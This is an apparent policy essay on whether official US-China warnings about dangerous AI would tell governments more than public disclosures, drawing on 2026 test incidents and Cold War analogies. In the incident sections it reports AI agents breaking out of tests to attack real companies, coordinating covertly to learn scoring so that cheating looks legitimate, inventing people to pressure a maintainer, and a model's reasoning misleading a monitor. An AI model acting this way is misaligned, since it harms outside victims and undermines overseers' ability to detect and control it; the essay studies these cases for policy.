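A threshold warning would mostly contain results from tests run with safeguards off. For released models, these results come out fairly soon. The AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The wait can be longer. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) records that OpenAI made GPT-4o available on 14 May 2024 and published the safety report with its risk scores 86 days later, on 8 August. That September, OpenAI released o1-preview and published its safety report and risk scores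 on the same day. All these dates depend on a release, so if a company decides that a model is too dangerous to sell, outsiders have no date by which to expect the results.

A single impressive success is weak evidence of how reliable a capability is. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Somebody who saw only the first group would think the model always succeeds at such tasks. For hacking, even a low success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker can often try again. A model with a 10 percent chance of getting in on each attempt has an 88 percent chance of getting in at least once in 20 attempts, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures.

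The laboratory may not know its model's failure rate precisely either. METR reports time horizons at 50 and 80 percent reliability but not at 99 percent, because measuring that accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A company that had tried an attack five times could warn that its model was capable of it, but could hardly tell the receiver how often the attack would fail.

Failures during training are even harder to see from outside. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow for more security work, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Amodei had disclosed a training delay. A company that is asking the whole industry to slow down has good reason to mention such a delay, but no such reason to mention a run that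 used a great deal of computing time and produced a mediocre model. An analyst might notice that a release was late, but could not tell from that alone whether the cause was a safety problem, a shortage of chips or a marketing decision. Knowing about abandoned runs could help competitors avoid the same mistakes, so a laboratory would resist including them in any message to Beijing.

A developer would most strongly resist disclosing its training methods. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. A warning rarely needs to include training methods. A bank's engineers, for example, need to know what the model can break into, not how the developer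 trained it. The exception is when the method itself is dangerous, for instance if it produces deceptive models no matter who uses it. A useful warning would then have to describe the method, even though that is what the developer most wants to hide.

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up research are the best example of how much private and public figures can differ. Brinsa recounts that the company's public report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. A private version that METR's staff read gave a central estimate just below two and said the overall figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", and that seems right. Both statements were true, but readers didn't learn how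 close they were until 5 November.

Good outside forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, though Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 in its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment. Most of the METR team settled on an overall rate of improvement about twice the historical one, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for some 80 percent of the increase. Outsiders lack a firm figure partly because nobody at Anthropic has established one. In informal polls, its staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

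The date of the next model is easier to guess. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so an analyst who expected a new model every one to three months would rarely have been far wrong. Knowing how good the next model will be is more valuable, and laboratories do forecast this. Anthropic showed METR its forecasts of a future model's scores and then redacted them. If Washington told Beijing that a laboratory expected to cross a dangerous threshold by the spring, Beijing would learn something it could not have learned by spying on finished models, because the capability would not exist yet.

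### Does the sending government know?

A state cannot tell its rivals what its laboratories have not told it. As Bessent said in the October interview that Brown reported, American reviews of new models are voluntary, and he placed the responsibility on "the people at the labs".

The US government once had a stronger right to information about unreleased models. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, and officials later proposed quarterly reporting, according to Pistillo and Stix. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State and foreign rules remain, but legislators wrote few of them with unreleased models in mind.

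| Rules | Who receives the information | What the rules require on unreleased models | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of the developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
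| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Reports of safety incidents | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Notice that a model has reached the "high impact" threshold; a full safety report only for models headed for the European market | Two weeks for the notice; around release for the full report |
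| China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | The Cyberspace Administration of China | Nothing, so long as the public in China can't use the model | Before a public service opens |

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering what a warning would need, because it deals directly with internal use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But the developer writes the assessment itself and sends the state a summary every three months, and in that time the frontier advances by a factor of about 1.8 on METR's trend. State officials may forward incident reports to the federal government after weighing trade secrets and national security, but they don't have to. News that a model had become dangerous would have to pass from the developer to a state emergency office and then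 to the Treasury before anyone could warn Beijing.

New York's deadline is much shorter, but it applies to incidents. If a laboratory's model has just become able to break into hardened networks but hasn't yet broken into any, the laboratory may have no incident to report under either state's law.

The EU requires developers to notify the Commission early, within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The threshold is usually based on the computing power used in training, so the notice shows that a model is large but not what it can do. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice give more detail around the time a model enters the European market. A laboratory that never sells a model there may not have to report anything. The EU is not a party to the US-China channel, and an American company could have told European officials more about its newest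 model than it had told its own government.

China's measures exempt developers that don't offer their models to the public. A company that opens a public service has to register it and pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion, and these assessments largely concern what the model might say to users. The Chinese government is therefore entitled to less information about unreleased models than California's government is, but in practice it can demand answers that no regulation entitles it to. The US federal government has less power to demand answers, but it may know better what to ask because private American companies publish reports of several hundred pages.

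Longer reports don't settle the matter, because the company decides what goes into them. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei admitting this in his September essay: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Even during eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR's staff worked from records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

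METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low but, unlike the company, finds it plausible that those models had already reached an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review 16 weeks after that date. If a government had promised to send a warning when a laboratory reached that threshold, its officials would have had to rely on the company's reading of the evidence during those weeks, because METR's stricter reading wasn't yet available.

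Officials tend to lag behind AI development even in simulations. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a war game about an AI race between the United States and China. It concludes that states will constantly be catching up with the last generation of AI unless they regulate the pace of development or invest in anticipating what comes next. This conclusion is based on the organisers' impressions of how players behaved, and real ministries may do better.

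In 2024, Pistillo and Stix proposed that developers break each dangerous capability down into earlier signs of it, and report each sign to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests revealed it. The institutes would then share these reports with one another, provided that the recipient could keep them secure. Governments could therefore warn each other well before a model had the full dangerous capability. This looks workable between allies, but American companies would be much less willing to report early signs if they thought their government would pass them to China. A plan to warn China could therefore reduce the domestic reports that the warnings depend on.

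Missing reports reduce the average information the channel carries. In the earlier invented example, Washington warned with probability 0.8 if the dangerous model existed and 0.05 if it didn't. If the laboratory tells Washington about its test results only half the time, true and false alarms both become half as common, at 0.4 and 0.025. A warning that does arrive is as convincing as before. It still raises a sceptical Beijing's estimate that the model exists from 0.05 to 0.46 and conveys 1.02 bits. But Beijing receives half as many warnings and can infer less from their absence, so the channel's average information falls from 0.12 bits to 0.05. Better diplomacy between the two capitals would not recover the difference, because the laboratory would not have given Washington the missing results.

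## How much did the world learn about the AI incidents of 2026 without official warnings?

A break-in is harder for a laboratory to hide than a test result, because a break-in has a victim. From July 2026, several AI companies and one government institute disclosed that models they were testing had got into, or tried to get into, systems outside the test. There is no public sign that any government had warned a rival about these cases, and the US-China channel did not yet exist. The disclosures are therefore a fair test of how much a foreign ministry can learn from public sources alone.

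### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. It could have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight model without safeguards. For five days, a government reading the disclosure could not tell even which country the attacker came from.

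On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Washington could have warned Beijing only about a day earlier, because OpenAI had just found out itself. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. An internal alarm went off on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI's staff found that passwords their agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face.

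There were signs of trouble before the agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages in a shared software store, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the store to reach other parts of the network, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken full control of the store. They closed the gaps they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. A government entitled to hear about such alerts might have learned of the problem two weeks before the break-in, but only if someone at OpenAI had thought the alerts worth passing on.

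The public account also changed as it grew. OpenAI first wrote that a "pre-release" model was involved, which would have led an analyst in Beijing to expect it on sale soon. A week later the company said the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. The first announcement also said the agents were looking for the answers to their test. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation that gave a different motive. According to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. They already had a way to produce the answers, and most wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

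So for five weeks, careful readers of the news had the motive wrong. Even if Washington had sent Beijing a warning in July, Beijing would probably have had it wrong too, because the warning would have relied on OpenAI's first understanding of events.

Even the August account had gaps. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators spent a total of six days working at OpenAI. OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour and reasoning, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It did not allow them to judge its safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of its own inquiry. Those dates left out activity in May and on 19 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including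 credentials for the company's security monitoring. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

A state with no special access could still follow the incidents closely. Thailand's cyber agency published ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's post. Its next notice, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), came two or three days after OpenAI's updates of 28 and 29 July.

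### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins by the next day. Anthropic told the public on 30 July. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

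In each case, Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a simulated target and told it that it had no internet access. A mistake in the setup, which the testing firm Irregular had provided, left the internet connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

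In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out a fourth break-in in January. Anthropic (2026) disclosed it on 9 September, after a wider search of 481 million records had found nothing else as serious.

By then Anthropic had also changed its explanation of the first three. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September it wrote that Claude had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. When researchers replayed the worst case with clearer signs that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also wrote in September that the model that attacked the company with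 the matching name had deleted records. Its July account of that attack had covered stolen credentials and access to a database.

On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had made the same mistake with some OpenAI models, which had then hacked a real target, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. CNN reported that month, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta had confirmed a similar case. In September, The Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, and Google confirmed the case.

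Anthropic learned from OpenAI's announcement where to look in its own records, although the announcement contained no information about Anthropic's models. Banerjee and his co-authors found a similar effect in their model of redundant disclosure. A warning from Beijing about a test that had gone wrong could have prompted American laboratories to check their records in the same way, even if newspapers had printed the story a week later.

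### A government's own test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute deliberately gave seven models internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

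The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. An alarm on the 28th led staff to the agents, and staff had stopped every run within an hour. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that British authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, heard about it the same day.

A foreign government may also have heard before the public. A reader commenting on the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) says the institute promptly brought in CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, among others. If so, this is the only case here in which one government told another directly. But Britain and the United States are allies and the models were American, so the institute had good practical reasons to call.

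A fuller explanation came only on 23 October, when the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

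The institute could find this behaviour only because Anthropic had given it the model. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, in September without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped work on some of its models three times between July and September 2026. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described that pause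 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

The September pause began on the day Bessent announced his proposal for a notification mechanism. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had told him about the pause, so he may have proposed sharing information about incidents with Beijing without knowing about one in the United States.

### Did Kimi send Chinese secrets to Anthropic?

In the Kimi case, the model had supposedly sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Bessent said in October that the case had helped make the Chinese realise "that this is a very powerful technology", as Brown reported.

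Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the threat report he was evidently referring to, describes something different. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, was secretly passing its customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. Over one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and it saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. Moonshot made the decision to send the requests, not a model. The case is evidence about Moonshot's business practices but hardly any evidence about how powerful Kimi is, since these customers were getting their answers from Claude.

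The data was sensitive. One customer, whom Anthropic judged probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had asked for an analysis of one person's movements using surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites. An engineer at a large state-owned enterprise had exposed working credentials belonging to several major Chinese companies. Anthropic says DeepSeek forwarded requests in the same way, and that those requests contained credentials for a Russian government database and details of a Chinese police system.

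These are Anthropic's allegations against its competitors. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story that Internazionale carried on 10 September, presents them as such. If they are accurate, an American company probably knew before the Chinese government did that Chinese military data had left the country. Some of Moonshot's staff must have known that they were forwarding customers' requests, but they had good reason not to tell those customers.

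According to the threat report, Anthropic shares what it finds with authorities where appropriate, so Washington may have known before Beijing too. Washington would have had little reason to tell Beijing, because a warning would have closed off a source of intelligence about China's military and police. The channel's wording would not have settled who owed a warning either, since the model was American but the company at fault and most of the exposed data were Chinese. Beijing could read about the incident in September along with everyone else. If Bessent is right about how Chinese officials reacted, a company's public report served the purpose of an official warning.

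### How much sooner could a warning have come?

| Case | When it happened | When the discloser knew | When the public learned | Who disclosed it | What remained undisclosed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The agents' instructions |
| Earlier misconduct by agents inside OpenAI | May to early July | In part, from May | 5 August, more fully on 26 August | OpenAI | Any independent account of it |
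| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | The victims' names and most of the records |
| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic | The victims' names and a detailed analysis |
| Break-ins by Meta's and Google's models | By August and September | Unclear | August and September | The companies, confirming press reports | Much of the timing |
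| Attacks during the UK institute's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | The institute | The name of the software project |
| OpenAI's pause | 20 September to 1 October | 20 September | By November | OpenAI | Whether US officials knew at the time |
| Moonshot forwards Chinese data to Claude | Probably between May and July | Unclear | September | Anthropic | The customers' names, and whether Moonshot told them |

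The longest delays came before anyone had discovered the incidents. Anthropic took at least six months to discover what its model had done in January, and an official warning could not have shortened that wait. A warning can only save the time between discovery and publication. That gap was about a day for Hugging Face, six days for Anthropic's first three cases, seven days for the British case, and somewhere between one and six weeks for the January case.

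In the earlier invented example, attackers had a 3 percent chance each day of getting into unpatched systems and doing $10 billion of damage. A day's notice would be worth $0.3 billion and a week's about $1.9 billion. These figures assume that the warning includes something the receiver can use.

For a bank, the most useful detail would have been the name of the faulty software. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, but it didn't name the product until the 28th. Foreign companies running the product would have wanted the name at once, and so would attackers, because the maker was still working on a fix. If Washington had privately given Beijing the name on the 20th, it would have helped Chinese banks protect themselves, but it would also have offered China's hackers a week's head start over other hackers.

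These cases support the argument that official warnings are redundant. A foreign ministry that read company blogs would have known what had happened, which models had done it and roughly how within about a week of most discoveries. It would also have learned something about an unreleased model. OpenAI's technical report describes the prototype as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and Redwood's summary attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to Sol. OpenAI had not planned to tell anyone about the prototype, and might never have done so if its agents had stayed contained.

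### What the companies left out

Each disclosure was also voluntary. No American official forced OpenAI to invite METR in, and OpenAI decided what METR could examine. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted laws requiring companies to admit outside investigators after serious incidents and give them the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

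METR's own work shows how much the withheld material can matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had also shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

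A reader in Beijing can learn from the review that the private evidence was worse than the public evidence, though not what that private evidence was. Knowing this would make an analyst less confident that Anthropic would catch the next incident, but it wouldn't help anyone defend a network against it.

Anthropic's September threat report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could contribute to biological weapons, including a plan for experiments at a military research institute to make a virus spread more easily. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and most of the biological agents, because the researchers might have meant no harm. Health ministries therefore can't tell from the report whether any of the cases involve their own countries, and a private message to the right government would add a great deal. Anthropic says it shared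 the findings from at least one of the cases with government authorities, without saying which.

### Incidents that nobody disclosed

The table can include only incidents that somebody found and disclosed, so it makes public information look more complete than it is. The delays in the table would be the same even if half of the year's incidents had never become public.

There are some clues about what the world did not learn. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in a separate report. Most of these were presumably milder than an attack on another company. METR wanted the companies to keep systematic logs of such events, which suggests not all of them did.

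Victims can't be relied on to notice intrusions. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the two companies that Anthropic reached had not. Anthropic's first search missed one incident in four. The company also tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the setting was simulated. Without OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic might not have searched that summer, and OpenAI had needed Hugging Face's help to connect its own alarm to the break-in. Much of what the world learned in those weeks can therefore be traced to Hugging Face's good security staff.

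The companies that disclosed break-ins by their own models are all American, except Google DeepMind, which is partly British. The one government body that disclosed any is British. No Chinese laboratory or ministry seems to have made a comparable disclosure, and the public knows about Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarding data only from Anthropic. Chinese models may have caused fewer incidents because they are somewhat less capable, or because their developers run fewer tests of this kind. The developers may also have found such incidents and not disclosed them.

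How much Washington should infer from this silence depends on how likely Chinese laboratories are to disclose an incident. Suppose American analysts start with a 50 percent estimate that a Chinese model broke into a real system during testing in 2026. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to 17 percent if Chinese laboratories would disclose eight in ten such incidents, but only to 47 percent if they would disclose one in ten. The second assumption looks closer to the truth. Starting from 47 percent, and with the same error rates as in the earlier examples, an official warning from Beijing would raise the estimate to 94 percent and convey about 0.7 bits. An American warning about Hugging Face, sent a day after OpenAI's announcement, would have conveyed almost no information about whether the break-in had happened.

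## What did earlier warnings add to what intelligence already knew?

The examples so far have used invented figures for what Beijing and Washington believe, because neither government publishes the real ones. Older cases allow a better test because archives have since opened, so historians can compare what one government told another with what the receiver's intelligence services already had.

### A hint to Stalin

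On the evening of 24 July 1945, during the Potsdam conference, President Harry Truman walked over to Joseph Stalin and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. American scientists had tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico eight days earlier. The State Department's *Editor's Note* on the exchange found no official record of it, but collects accounts by Truman and three other senior figures. Stalin asks no questions in any of them. Truman wrote on the back of a photograph, now in the Truman Library (1945), that Stalin "didn't realize what I was talking about".

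He was mistaken. According to the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*, Stalin had known about the bomb project three years before Truman did. Two weeks before the exchange, the Soviet state security service had prepared a letter for Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw Soviet atomic work. The National Security Archive's *Letter from the USSR People’s Commissar for State Security* (1945) shows that Soviet agents had supplied the month of the planned test, the bomb's main material, its expected power and the size of American stocks. Their test date was six days too early, and their estimate of the bomb's power was about a third of the true figure or less. The letter's Russian editors think Beria quite possibly told Stalin before he left for Potsdam, but nobody had searched Stalin's archives for the original.

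Truman gave less detail than the spies had. According to Vyacheslav Molotov, Truman never used the word "atomic". He did let Stalin know that the weapon worked and, according to Secretary of State James Byrnes, that the United States would use it very soon unless Japan surrendered. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, later thought that the test's success was the only surprise. If Stalin had given the test a 50 percent chance of success, learning that it had worked gave him one bit of information, and if he had given it 90 percent, he gained 0.15 bits. Either way, he would have found out 13 days later, when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

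This is close to an ideal case for the redundancy argument, yet the message seems to have changed what Stalin did. The historian Michael Gordin quotes Marshal Georgy Zhukov's recollection that, the same evening, Stalin told Molotov to talk to the Soviet bomb project's scientific director about speeding up the work. Gordin concludes that Truman appears to have accelerated the programme he hoped to forestall. That conclusion rests on a memoir, and Hiroshima would presumably have had the same effect two weeks later.

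Truman was deliberately vague. Byrnes later explained that he had not wanted Stalin to grasp the bomb's potential and hurry into the war against Japan. An American official who told Beijing only that some laboratory had "a new model of unusual ability" would reveal about as little today. The comparison does not extend to spying, though, because Soviet agents had spent years inside a single government project, and nobody has shown that Beijing has comparable sources on unreleased American models.

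### What radioactive dust could show

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb without telling anyone. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on special filters. Burr (2009) notes that this was the detection system's 112th alert, and that natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The president received a first report on 9 September, when officials were still unsure of the cause, according to History News Network. By 19 September, Air Force scientists had concluded that the debris came from a plutonium bomb and had dated the explosion to within about three days. On 23 September Truman announced "evidence that within recent weeks an atomic explosion occurred" (*Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, 1949).

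The CIA had expected the Soviet bomb much later. In 1946 its analysts thought one would appear between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. Steury observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) that the forecasts had become more precise and less accurate. The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little uranium.

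The analysts also had contrary evidence. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of highly purified calcium to the Soviet Union every month. American industry took six to ten years to make that much. Calcium of that purity is useful for producing uranium metal, and the analysts knew of no other use for so much of it. They calculated from these shipments that the Soviets might be making 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but discounted the figure because it did not fit their estimate of the uranium reserves.

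Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* found that forecasters with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer wait for a Soviet atomic bomb than those with less, and were further from the truth. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told the Senate in 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years. Unlike most other forecasters, he knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. The uranium shortage did slow Soviet engineers, but Groves had not allowed for what Stalin was willing to do to overcome it.

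If Moscow had announced the test the day it happened, Washington could have had the news three weeks before its own scientists were sure. But Washington might not have believed the announcement. In November 1947, nearly two years before the Soviet Union had a bomb, Molotov had said in a speech that the secret of the atomic bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Suppose American analysts in August 1949 gave a 5 percent chance that Moscow had a bomb, and thought Moscow would claim one 80 percent of the time if it had one and 60 percent of the time if it didn't. An announcement would then have raised their estimate to less than 7 percent, compared with 46 percent for the more reliable sender in the earlier example.

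Moscow's actual statement after Truman's announcement shows why scepticism was reasonable. The Soviet news agency suggested that large-scale blasting work might have attracted attention abroad, and added that the country had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947. *Grave Doubts Held*, on Papers Past, reported that the Russian and English versions differed over whether the country had had the weapon itself that year. An American survey of foreign reactions, released by the CIA, found that the few commentators who discussed the 1947 claim did not believe it. Washington learned more from the debris on the filters than Moscow was prepared to say, and nobody had to rely on Moscow's statement.

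Radioactive dust was less useful after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, because other countries needed to know what was still happening at the plant. On the morning of 28 April, workers arriving at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station set off radiation alarms. Swedish defence researchers worked out from the mix of radioactive substances that a reactor had had an accident, and traced the air back over the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. they had listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl, according to a Swedish account published by the National Security Archive.

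Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked Soviet officials for information. One diplomat telephoned three Soviet agencies, but officials kept denying that they knew of any problem until the evening news, according to *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*, a press report from the time. At nine o'clock a newsreader read a four-sentence statement, which Time printed in full. It said that an accident had damaged one reactor at Chernobyl, the authorities were dealing with the consequences, the victims were receiving help, and a government commission had been set up.

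If the Swedes had thought their five suspected sites equally likely, the Soviet statement conveyed 2.3 bits by naming one of them. A Swedish health official would have had more use for a forecast of how much more radioactive material was coming, but the statement gave no information about that. According to GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, emergency crews did not stop the release until 6 May. Agency reports in the archive of BTA, the Bulgarian news agency, record that on 30 April Western experts were still guessing at the reactor's condition and President Ronald Reagan had sent Mikhail Gorbachev a message of concern.

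The Soviet Union took even longer to explain the cause. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) shows that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top body, heard on 3 July that both the reactor's design and its staff were at fault. In August a Soviet delegation presented a long report to experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. The report was far more open than the April statement, but it put most of the blame on the operators. Countries downwind could not have learned about the design fault by measuring the air. The fault mattered for safety because the Soviet Union was running other reactors of the same type.

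Governments responded with the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which opened for signature in September 1986, five months after the explosion. If an accident could send a dangerous release across a border, the state responsible must immediately tell the countries that might be affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the likely course of events and the size and composition of the release. Swedish instruments could not supply most of this information. States do not have to report accidents that stay within their own borders, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

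No equivalent list exists for the US-China channel. If the two governments wrote one, the convention suggests that it should cover things outsiders can't observe, such as whether an escaped agent is still running and what it was trying to do. The convention's exemptions would be a poor model, however, because a near miss inside an American laboratory can be a useful warning to a Chinese laboratory that is about to run the same test, even though nothing has crossed a border.

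### A programme that left few traces

Biological weapons laboratories release nothing that a weather plane could collect, unless there is a serious accident. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates a massive expansion of the Soviet programme to the end of 1971, a few months before Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons. The programme grew to 40 or 50 research, development and production sites, many of which belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

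American intelligence already knew some of this. In the declassified parts of the CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), analysts judged that the Soviets had added genetic engineering to their weapons research over the previous decade and could switch ordinary microbiology plants to military production within days or weeks. The analysts were right about the direction of the research but unsure of its scale. They could not firmly connect the research with the testing they had observed, and did not believe that the new agents were available in large quantities. They also appear to have been too confident about "yellow rain" attacks in Southeast Asia, which they treated as proven. A University of Maryland (2013) presentation on the programme says that the Soviet Union was not producing the fungal toxins behind that accusation.

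In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, the intelligence officer recalled "considerable worries" in Britain about Soviet compliance in the 1980s, but said people had been very dismissive of them. Zabrocka (2013), in *Under the Microscope*, a student thesis based on declassified documents, blames the American underestimate mainly on biology's dual-use nature. An institute that studies dangerous microbes may be making vaccines or weapons, and the two look much alike from outside.

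In late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The Spectator (1993), which was the first to name him in the British press, says he confirmed existing suspicions. He also added a good deal that was new, because he could describe Biopreparat's size and purpose, which 18 years of watching from outside had not revealed.

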